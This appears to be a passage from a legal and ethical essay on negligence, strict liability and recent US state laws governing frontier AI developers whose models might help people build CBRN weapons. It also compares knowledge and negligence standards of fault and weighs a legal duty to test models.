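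Even if the model made the difference, a court might decide that the crime broke the chain of causation. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the manufacturers of the fertiliser that they believed the bomber had used. The Tenth Circuit rejected their claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because making such a bomb was so complicated that few people could do it, so the manufacturers could not have been expected to foresee the crime. An AI company would have trouble making that argument if its model had made a weapon less complicated to build, and its own test reports might be evidence against it.

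Other victims of terrorism have had more success in court. In 1985, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey received an internal report warning that the public garage under the World Trade Center was vulnerable to a car bomb. It kept the garage open, and terrorists bombed it in 1993. A jury later found the Port Authority 68% responsible and the terrorists 32%. New York's highest court overturned that result in 2011, but because the Authority had been acting as a government body and was immune. A private AI company has no such immunity. The testers' report on the engineer's model looks a lot like the 1985 warning.

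The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, supports the families. Under section 449, if someone's conduct is negligent because a crime was likely, the crime doesn't excuse that person. AI developers expect some users to ask for help with weapons, which is why they build filters against such requests. The attacker's crime is therefore probably a weaker defence for an AI company now than it was for a fertiliser company in 1995. The families' bigger problem would be proving that the attacker needed the model.

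### Why the engineer seldom pays

If the families win, the company will almost certainly pay. An employer is liable for the negligence of its employees in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This gives victims a defendant with money. It also puts the cost on the party that profits from the work, directs it and can buy insurance.

In principle the engineer is still liable for her own carelessness, but the families would gain little by suing someone who couldn't pay the damages for even one death. In California, section 2802 of the Labor Code would generally require her employer to cover losses she incurred as a direct result of doing her job. Negligence law therefore affects her mostly through her employer, and that may or may not change how she works.

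A patient or client can sue a doctor or lawyer personally for malpractice, but courts have seldom applied the malpractice standard to people who write software. That work requires no licence or training, and experts disagree about what competent practice is. Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, has argued that the standard nevertheless suits ordinary software development.

Malpractice law is more lenient than ordinary negligence in one respect. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) explains that it replaces reasonable care with customary care. A professional who follows a practice that competent colleagues accept has usually met the standard. He thinks this makes sense where a service is essential, mistakes can be severe and nobody can define a single correct way to work. If courts applied customary care to AI developers today, the few companies that build the most capable models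 would in effect set their own standard.

### The Hand formula

What, then, would a reasonable company have done? The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that care is due when its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

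B < P × L

Suppose a company could run a $2 million uplift study before releasing a model. Suppose also that releasing the model without the study adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, and that the study would lead the company to remove that added risk. Each life is valued at $13 million, close to the figure US government agencies use when weighing the costs of safety rules. All of these inputs are assumptions.

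| Deaths in the attack | Expected loss (P × L) | Does care require the $2 million study? | Added risk at which the study breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $130,000 | No | 1 in 650 |
| 10,000 | $13 million | Yes | 1 in 65,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.3 billion | Yes | 1 in 6.5 million |

The formula requires the study only above about 1,540 deaths. Even in the 10,000-death case, the formula would not require the study if it would remove only a tenth of the added risk, because its expected benefit would fall to $1.3 million.

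Nobody has measured these quantities. No one is known to have carried out an attack with a model's help, so there is no record from which to estimate P. Hong's trial left the effect of models very uncertain even on a harmless stand-in task. The number of deaths depends on the weapon and on the attacker's luck. One honest expert could put P × L at $10,000 and another at $1 billion, and a jury would have no good way to choose between them.

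The formula is more useful for precautions that take little money or effort. A $50,000 set of automated tests that removed the whole risk would be worth its cost even in the 100-death case. It takes the engineer almost no effort to ask whether anyone has screened her training data, and it takes her manager very little time to read the testers' report before setting a launch date. Reasonable care almost certainly requires these precautions, whatever the true value of P.

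B includes the loss of legitimate research that safeguards block, even though the company doesn't bear that loss. L likewise includes harm to everyone, not just the damages the company might have to pay. A company that compared the cost of the study with its own likely legal bills would be using the wrong formula.

### What other developers do

Because P and L are so uncertain, a court would probably look at what other companies do. Hand also considered industry practice in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs had lost their barges and cargo in a storm. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. Hand held the owners liable anyway. He thought that common practice is often reasonable, but that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution, so courts must decide for themselves what care requires.

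The leading AI developers test their most capable models for biological and chemical risk before release. A competitor that ran no such tests would find it very hard to defend its conduct as reasonable. But a developer that did run them might still be negligent. Few companies run trials with human participants, and thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons are less common than thresholds for biological ones. If a radiological attack followed, a jury could find that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt precautions, as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* were too slow to adopt radios.

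The comparison has limits, because the tug owners could buy a cheap radio that was known to work, while AI developers have no equally reliable test of uplift. A court might therefore be more lenient with AI companies about difficult measurements than about simple filters, security and record-keeping.

### Reasonable care in state law

California's legislators nearly made the duty clearer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. They would have had to test each model before release and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained,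 they could not have released the model. Every year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance.

The bill also described how to judge whether a developer had been careful. Four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it had followed that protocol;
3. whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
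4. how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk.

Comparing a developer with its peers, without treating the result as conclusive, follows *The T.J. Hooper*. A judge in an ordinary negligence case could sensibly use the same list today.

Only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill, and could have sought damages as well as penalties. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. The bill left other law in place, so the families could still have brought their own negligence claim.

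Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also feared that the bill would give the public a false sense of security, and thought it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses. The point about small models is a good one for biology, where a specialised tool could matter more than a general chatbot. But it is a reason to add small models to the bill rather than to exempt large ones from the duty. Newsom did not criticise the idea of reasonable care itself.

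Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

| Law or bill | Status | Must the developer avoid unreasonable risk? | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Yes | Penalties of up to 10%, then 30%, of computing cost; damages |
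| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | No; it must publish its safety framework and report incidents | Penalties of up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | No; its duties are much like California's | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | No; similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
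| Illinois SB 3261 | Introduced; not known to have passed | Yes | Penalties of up to $1 million |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Returned to committee May 2026 | No | No liability for the worst harms unless intentional or reckless |

None of the three laws that passed forbids a developer to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The version of New York's law that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. That ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. She signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

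JD Supra points out that the phrase "unreasonable risk" would have left questions for regulators and courts. Developers understandably want to know before a release whether they are breaking the law, but negligence law has always left them with this uncertainty, whether or not a statute repeats the standard.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But this finding is in the introductory part, and the duties that follow are mainly about disclosure. The Legislature's analysis of the bill records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

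### What the disclosure laws add

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws and finds their definitions nearly identical. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One kind of incident involves help with a CBRN weapon. For this kind, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) specifies "expert-level assistance". That isn't the same as uplift, because a model could help a novice a great deal without reaching an expert's level.

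However, the definition does specify the baseline. It excludes information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore argue that similar information is available in a textbook or on a website, but not that it is available from a rival's chatbot.

The laws also impose a standard of care on what developers tell the public. Illinois prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California's law has the same exception. An executive who sincerely but carelessly announces that a model can't help with weapons could therefore put the company in breach. Oddly, these states don't require reasonable care in developing the models that create the risk.

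Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to do so. A company whose framework promised the $2 million study could save at least $1 million by skipping it, if the penalty were its only concern. It could also write a framework that promised no study.

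Smaller developers have lighter duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what every developer covered by New York's law must publish about a new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The list does not include risk assessments. A small company with a dangerous biology model could therefore comply without publishing anything about the danger, which is close to the problem that worried Newsom.

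Illinois added the yearly audit through a bill that passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make their pay depend on the result. The auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its framework, and describe any material departures.

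Victims can't sue under the Illinois law, but they keep their existing rights. In an ordinary negligence case, the families could use the company's framework and the audit as evidence of what it had promised and whether it had followed through. Illinois courts also generally treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. The company would argue that the legislature ruled this out when it declined to create a private right to sue, and a court would have to decide. A disclosure law could therefore make a negligence claim easier to prove without changing the standard of care.

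### The two companies' bills

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported opposing bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a transparency report. The bill defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, and expressly includes harm from CBRN weapons.

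The bill would have removed liability for negligence only in the worst cases. Suppose a careless release leads to an attack that kills 99 people and does less than $1 billion in property damage. The families could sue, and at $13 million a life, the deaths alone amount to a loss of almost $1.3 billion. If the attack killed 100 people, a developer that had published its documents would owe nothing for its negligence. This is backwards, because under the Hand formula a larger possible loss requires more care.

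The published documents would also have given fairly little detail. The protocol has to include only a "high-level summary" of testing, thresholds and safeguards, and the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets. The bill waives both documents if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee that a model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated. ChatGPT agent shows the weakness of that exception, since OpenAI thought a series of small improvements had brought its models close to a dangerous threshold.

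Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill because, the company said, this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. OpenAI also hopes that state laws will inform a national framework. Its position has some merit. A company that faces unlimited liability for a stranger's crime might withhold a model that would have saved lives, and the bill would still have punished recklessness.

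Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates, since reckless developers would have remained liable, but it fairly describes the bill's effect on negligence claims after a catastrophe. Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which would have barred a large developer from using or deploying a model if doing so posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The developer's safety plan would have had to be good enough to prevent such a risk if carried out, so a company could not have complied by following a weak plan. Auditors would also have had to identify any parts of the plan that were too vague to check.

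SB 3261 gave victims no new right to damages, because only the Attorney General could recover penalties. Anthropic was also among the groups whose requests shaped the amendments to SB 315, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. One amendment clarified that the law creates no civil liability, though it isn't clear who requested that amendment. The two companies therefore disagreed about whether to take away victims' existing negligence claims, but neither of the bills they backed would have made those claims easier to win.

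The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records. SB 315 has since weakened the case for reviving it. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and reports in Illinois under SB 315 anyway, so the state would get very little in return for the protection in SB 3444.

### The case for strict liability

Some lawyers think even a negligence standard is too lenient on developers. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that for highly dangerous activities the defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach of SB 3444 "pretty indefensible" and has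 worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability.

The best argument for strict liability is that nobody outside the company has enough information to apply the Hand formula. In a negligence case, the families have to prove which precaution the company should have taken, but the company has the test results, logs and specialists. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove this. A company that expects to pay for every death has its own reason to estimate the probability of harm and take any precaution worth the money.

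Strict liability also makes a company consider the risk that remains after it has been careful. The economist Steven Shavell made this argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose good safeguards leave a 1 in 100,000 chance that a release will contribute to 10,000 deaths. If each life is valued at $13 million, the expected loss is $1.3 million. The company took reasonable care, so under negligence the public bears that loss. Strict liability shifts it to the company, which might then decide that a model with little medical value isn't worth releasing.

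In *AI Malpractice*, Choi reaches a similar conclusion for the near future, favouring strict liability while AI is new and society can do without it. As AI becomes essential, he expects courts to move to ordinary negligence where experts agree on standards and to malpractice where the work depends on professional judgement. People who depend on AI at work may think it is already essential.

The existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities may not cover chatbots. Courts usually apply it only if an activity stays highly dangerous despite reasonable care and is not in common use, and millions of people use chatbots, mostly for harmless things. The families might have a stronger case if they defined the activity narrowly, as offering the public a model that its own developer has rated able to help novices with a known weapon.

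The attacker's crime is also still an obstacle to strict liability, though perhaps a smaller one. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable for the damage to nearby homes, despite the crime. Some courts would disagree, and even under strict liability a plaintiff would still have to prove that the attacker succeeded because of the model.

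A more basic objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. If a model helps a laboratory find a new antibiotic, most of the value goes to patients. A company that had to pay for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit might hold back a model that would, on balance, save lives. The protein designers who value openness would probably object for the same reason, since a university laboratory that gives its software away earns nothing from it.

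No company can pay for the worst case. At $13 million a life, a million deaths come to $13 trillion. Under either rule, a developer that would be bankrupt after the first few thousand deaths has no financial reason to worry about the rest. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where much worse harm could easily have happened, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. He would also require them to carry insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear reactor operators buy insurance and contribute to a common fund, and in exchange the law caps what they owe. An insurer asked to cover a biology model would want its own estimate of P before setting a price and could refuse to insure a developer that had not run the tests.

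## The same conduct judged by knowledge and by negligence

Professional bodies and most courts can reach opposite verdicts on the same conduct depending on whether they ask what people at the company knew or how careful they were. A court applying strict liability wouldn't consider either question.

A professional society that forbids its members to contribute to material uplift towards a CBRN weapon must choose a level of fault. It could ban only knowing contributions, or reckless and negligent ones too. Negligence here means a failure to take reasonable care, as in a civil suit, not the "gross deviation" that the *Model Penal Code* requires. In each of the five cases below, the model gives novices material uplift, since otherwise nobody would have contributed to any.

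| Case | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer learns that a client wants a weapon and keeps improving the client's model | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| A team finds that its model gives uplift, adds good safeguards and releases it | At fault, if the society reads the rule literally | Not at fault, if the remaining risk is justified | Not at fault, if the release is reasonable |
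| A team hears only that testers can't rule out uplift, and releases the model without added safeguards | Not at fault | Probably at fault | At fault |
| A team runs no test, though its peers do, because the risk never occurs to anyone | Not at fault | Not at fault | At fault |
| A manager cancels a test so that there will be no record of the result | At fault only if he thought uplift highly probable | At fault if he saw a substantial risk | At fault |

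The engineer with the client is the easy case because she knows whom she is helping and what he wants. She breaks all three rules if she keeps working after she finds out, but none if she stops that day, even though her earlier work may still help him.

For the team that found uplift and added safeguards, the knowledge rule is, more surprisingly, the strictest of the three, because only recklessness and negligence require the risk to be unjustified. The team is practically certain that a few people will get past the safeguards, so it knowingly contributes to uplift even if the model will save many more lives than it endangers. A surgeon likewise knows that some of her patients will die on the operating table, but that doesn't make her careless. The society could solve the problem by banning only contributions that are both knowing and unjustified. Under a criminal statute, the team would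 need a separate defence of justification, because section 2.02(5) allows proof of knowledge to satisfy a requirement of recklessness or negligence.

A team that hears only "we can't rule it out" doesn't know that its model gives uplift, because the phrase could mean a 2% chance or a 90% chance. But the team was warned of a risk and released the model anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards when they faced the same uncertainty in 2025, so a release without them is hard to defend. With the same safeguards, the team would probably have broken none of the three rules.

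Only a negligence standard covers a team that never thought of testing. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on fault in AI systems, treats a failure to do rigorous adversarial testing as strong evidence that a developer breached its duty of care. In a lawsuit, the team would reply that nobody can know what a test would have found. But Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that courts often help victims overcome this lack of proof. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

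The manager is the hardest to place. If he believed that uplift was highly probable and cancelled the test to avoid confirming it, he was willfully blind, which counts as knowledge. But if he put the chance at one in five and was worried about how a bad result would look in court, both he and the team that never thought about the risk would be cleared under the knowledge rule and found at fault under the negligence rule. Most people would say that he behaved much worse than the team, but only a recklessness rule distinguishes between them.

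A society that adopted the bare knowledge rule would therefore punish the team that tested its model and let this manager go.

### What an uncertain result lets someone know

Suppose the engineer's company has run no trial of its own, and her colleagues' best evidence is the Boston laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied novices' success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Does someone who reads and believes that estimate know that models give uplift?

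To answer, it helps to turn the range into probabilities. Assume that the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its centre is then halfway between the logarithms of the two ends of the range, and the range is 3.92 standard deviations wide:

centre = (ln 0.74 + ln 2.62) ÷ 2 = (−0.30 + 0.96) ÷ 2 = 0.33

standard deviation = (0.96 + 0.30) ÷ 3.92 = 0.32

Models help at all if the ratio is above 1, which has a logarithm of 0. They double the success rate if it is at least 2, which has a logarithm of 0.69. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above the centre. Then:

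P(some uplift) = Φ(0.33 ÷ 0.32) = Φ(1.03) ≈ 85%

P(a doubling) = 1 − Φ((0.69 − 0.33) ÷ 0.32) = 1 − Φ(1.13) ≈ 13%

The trial's own statistical model gave an 85.5% probability of some uplift, so the approximation seems good enough. The same method gives a probability for any other claim about the size of the effect.

| Claim about a typical task | Probability | Does a reader who accepts the estimate know it? |
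|---|---|---|
| Models raise the success rate at all | 85% | Arguably yes |
| They raise it by at least a tenth | 77% | Arguable either way |
| They raise it by at least half | 41% | No |
| They at least double it | 13% | No, though the risk may be substantial |
| They at least triple it | 1% | No |

She has read one number in one paper, and whether she "knew" depends on which claim the society's rule requires her to know. If the rule covers any uplift, she probably knows enough to break it, but if it covers only "material" uplift and that means a doubling, she doesn't.

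Whether she acts knowingly also depends on whether the rule describes uplift as a fact or as a result. Section 2.02(7) of the Code accepts awareness of a high probability as knowledge of a fact, and 85% is arguably high enough. But the Code requires practical certainty for knowledge of a result, and 85% falls short of that. So she might knowingly work on a model that gives uplift without knowingly causing uplift.

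Section 2.02(7) also has an exception for a person who actually believes that the fact does not exist. In the trial, slightly fewer people finished the main sequence of tasks with models than without them. A colleague who read only that result could sincerely conclude that models don't help, so under the section he would not know that they do, whatever the full estimate implies. Asking the participants might not have corrected him, because Hong and colleagues found that people with models came to think the models were less helpful over the eight weeks.

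Recklessness is easier to establish than knowledge from the same evidence. A 13% chance that a model doubles novices' success is surely a substantial risk when thousands of people could die, though it is too low to count as knowledge. That chance is also well above the 2.5% at which safeguards became worth having in the earlier example.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so someone deciding about a newer model knows less than the table suggests.

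### The case for requiring knowledge

People should be able to tell in advance whether they are about to break a rule. An engineer usually has a fair idea of what she knows, but she can't be sure what a disciplinary panel will later call reasonable, especially when honest experts' estimates of the probability of an attack differ by several orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to a bare negligence rule, although the knowledge rule is not much clearer, as the 85% shows. A professional society could also publish a list of what it expects, such as asking who has screened the training data, and protect members who followed it. The Code gives a similar defence to someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that turned out to be wrong.

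The second argument concerns open research. A doctoral student who has written a protein-design tool can't pay for a $2 million study. If she might be negligent for releasing the tool without one, she may keep it to herself, and patients could lose a treatment. Admittedly, the standard of reasonable care is lower for people with little money and a tool of limited power. Ramakrishnan adds that courts can find that no duty of care exists in a whole category of cases if liability would place too great a burden on the community. But the student has to decide this month, before any court has ruled. The flexibility that makes negligence fair in the end does little to help her beforehand, so she needs a published list more than the big companies do.

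It also seems unfair to blame people for crimes they could not have foreseen. This is an argument against strict liability, but it gives no reason to prefer a knowledge rule to a negligence rule, because both excuse blameless ignorance. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, give the example of someone who puts sugar in a cup of tea without knowing that it contains arsenic. Hardly anyone would blame him. A developer whose model helped an attacker in a way that no expert had imagined would be in much the same position.

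Fair notice and open research seem the better arguments, and they are strongest when the penalty is severe. Few people would want to imprison a researcher for thoughtlessness. A professional society could reasonably reserve expulsion for members who knew or saw the risk, and require a careless member to take a course.

### The case for negligence

Negligence matters most for the team that never thought of testing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually think that a person is responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and her state of knowledge made it proper to hold her to account. They disagree about what that state of knowledge must be. One of the main debates covered in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* is whether people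 deserve blame only if they were aware of doing wrong.

*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views of when people are to blame for not knowing something. Volitionists think people are to blame only if they were aware that they ought to find out more. Attributionists think people are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

On the attributionist view, the team's blame depends on why nobody thought of biological risk. They are to blame if they never cared what strangers might do with the model, but they may not be if they were overworked and a specialist they had asked to list the dangers left this one out.

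The volitionist view is the most lenient toward ignorance, but it seems to excuse the team less often than one might expect. An engineer who has read the ACM code knows that she should evaluate systems for possible risks. If she doesn't, she knowingly ignores a duty to inquire. A code of conduct therefore makes it harder to plead ignorance even on this view, though someone who has never seen a code could still do so.

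The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse in organisations only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In his view, an executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is still not excused if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

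The best objection to judging by negligence is the risk of hindsight bias. After an attack, every remark about the model's skill at biology will look like a warning, and a panel may find carelessness where there was only bad luck. The panel can guard against this by checking dated records of what the team had heard, if they exist, and by looking at what other developers were doing at the time.

### The incentive not to test

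Supporters of a negligence rule also argue that a knowledge rule discourages testing, since a company can avoid knowing about a danger by not testing for it. They are right, but a negligence rule discourages testing too.

Suppose a company could run the $2 million study before a release. There is a 30% chance that it would find uplift, in which case the company would spend $50 million on safeguards and delay:

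expected cost of testing = $2 million + (0.3 × $50 million) = $17 million

Suppose also that skipping the study adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and that the safeguards would remove this added risk. If a court found the company at fault, the company would lose everything it owns, say $50 billion.

| Rule | Expected cost to the company of not testing | What the company saves by not testing |
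|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nothing, because it didn't know | $17 million |
| Negligence | $50 billion ÷ 10,000 = $5 million | $12 million |

If a life is valued at $13 million, the public would gain $130 million on average from the study, so the company ought to run it. But the company would lose money by running it under either rule. The negligence rule works better if an attack is more likely. If the probability were 1 in 1,000, not testing would cost the company $50 million, so it would run the study out of self-interest. Under the knowledge rule, the company would have no financial reason to run the study at any probability.

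These figures are invented and omit reputation, customers and conscience. They also omit the effect of the test report itself, which may matter more. Ramakrishnan explains that a company can cite its tests as proof of care, but that the victims' lawyers may use the same documents to show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. This can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Both effects appear in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, while the family alleged that it had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

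Other industries have behaved as this argument predicts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, reports evidence from cyber insurance that lawyers suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) similarly found that environmental law failed to make companies assess the harm they might do, and penalised those that did assess it with more regulation.

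Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem. Ramakrishnan considers a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights or run the model itself. If the company runs the model, it can keep logs that may later prove an attacker used it, but if it publishes the weights, there are no logs and victims will find it much harder to prove their case. Publishing is therefore more dangerous but legally safer for the company under both strict liability and negligence, though under negligence the company does have to worry that a jury will find the choice careless.

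### Knowledge divided among many people

Each case so far has involved one person or team who either knew or didn't, but in a large company the facts are usually spread across several people. Our engineer knows which data went into the model. A tester knows that novices did better on one task when they used the model. A third employee, who reviews flagged conversations, has noticed some users making surprising progress.

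Suppose each of them starts by thinking that there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that the model gives material uplift. Suppose also that each fact is eight times as likely to turn up if the model gives uplift as if it doesn't, and that the three facts are independent:

with one fact: odds of 8 to 19, or about 30%

with all three: odds of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 19, or about 96%

None of the three is aware of a high probability, although they would be nearly certain if they pooled what they know. Under a knowledge rule applied to each person separately, nobody is at fault. A company could arrange this by keeping its teams apart. Recklessness and negligence standards work better here, because 30% is a substantial risk and any of the three could have asked the others.

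When the defendant is a company, a court can sometimes combine what individual employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. A federal appeals court allowed a jury to do this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Other courts have been reluctant to go that far, and the approach does not show which employee was at fault.

Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of the problem. In a *responsibility void*, people together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is *fragmented*, some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. The case of the three employees looks more like fragmentation. The engineer may be responsible for not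 asking what was in her data, and the tester for not passing on a result, while neither is responsible for the whole uplift.

Thompson thinks individuals escape responsibility too easily in such cases. He rejects the excuse that a colleague would have done the same work, which our engineer was tempted to use at the start. If it excuses her, it also excuses the colleague and everyone else who could have taken the job, so nobody is responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused an attack, but easy to say who decided to withhold the list of training data from testers.

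Thompson admits that this has a limit, because the harm may be far greater than everybody's faults combined seem to account for. He therefore shifts attention to the people who designed the organisation or could have changed it. He wants organisations to appoint named overseers who watch for structural defects and answer for them later. An overseer should be independent and know the organisation well, but he concedes that these requirements conflict, since people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it.

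For an AI developer, that could mean one person who receives the data lists, the test results and the flagged conversations, and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. She would have all three facts and be aware of the 96%. If she did nothing, she would be at fault even under the knowledge rule.

### A duty to test

If neither a knowledge standard nor a negligence standard gives companies enough reason to test, a legislature or a professional body could require testing directly. Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement published on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, recommended duties to test models for capabilities that people could misuse and to build safeguards that users can't easily remove. He reasoned that leading developers are in the best position to find dangerous capabilities before they cause harm. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends the same duties to Congress, along with strict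 liability for harm from CBRN weapons.

Under a duty to test, the team that ran no test and the manager who cancelled one would both be at fault immediately. An inspector could establish this by asking to see the report, without waiting for an attack or proving what anyone had been thinking. The duty would also leave fewer people ignorant. After a test, the thoughtless team would know that it had found uplift, or at least that it couldn't rule uplift out, and the ordinary standards would apply to whatever it did next.

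Some politicians and researchers object to regulating before there is evidence of harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote several, including Governor Newsom on his veto of SB 1047, and answer that demanding too much evidence first can make the evidence harder to get. They argue that regulation should aim first to help people find and study the risks. Their reply is convincing for a duty to test, which produces evidence without banning anything. They also want the law to require documentation. Without that requirement, a developer has a reason to suppress records of danger.

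In the example above, even if the company were certain to be caught, the penalty would have to exceed $12 million under a negligence rule, or $17 million under a knowledge rule, to make testing the cheaper choice. The maximum for a first violation in California, New York and Illinois is $1 million.

A duty to test could also produce useless tests. A company might choose questions that reveal little, or make no real effort to draw out the model's ability. The rule would have to set a minimum standard for the tests. It would also need a duty to act on the result, since otherwise a company could find uplift, file the report and release the model unchanged. The duty should probably come in stages so that small developers can meet it. Everyone could run a cheap automated test, which the doctoral student could finish in an afternoon if someone gave it to her. Only those who couldn't rule out uplift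 would go on to expert testers, and only the makers of the most capable models would have to run trials with people.

Ramakrishnan considers a gentler alternative, in which a developer would owe extra damages after a harm if it had not hired competent independent evaluators or had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. He doubts this would be enough, because a company facing bankruptcy has little to fear from more damages. In 2024 he thought it might be too early to regulate AI safety directly. He now thinks that the law must require developers to investigate these risks, and that independent parties must be able to check that they do, because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

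### Protection for those who test and disclose

Testing could also become more common if it were less risky for testers. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US agency NTIA, notes that one could protect either AI companies or independent researchers. The case for protecting researchers is much stronger.

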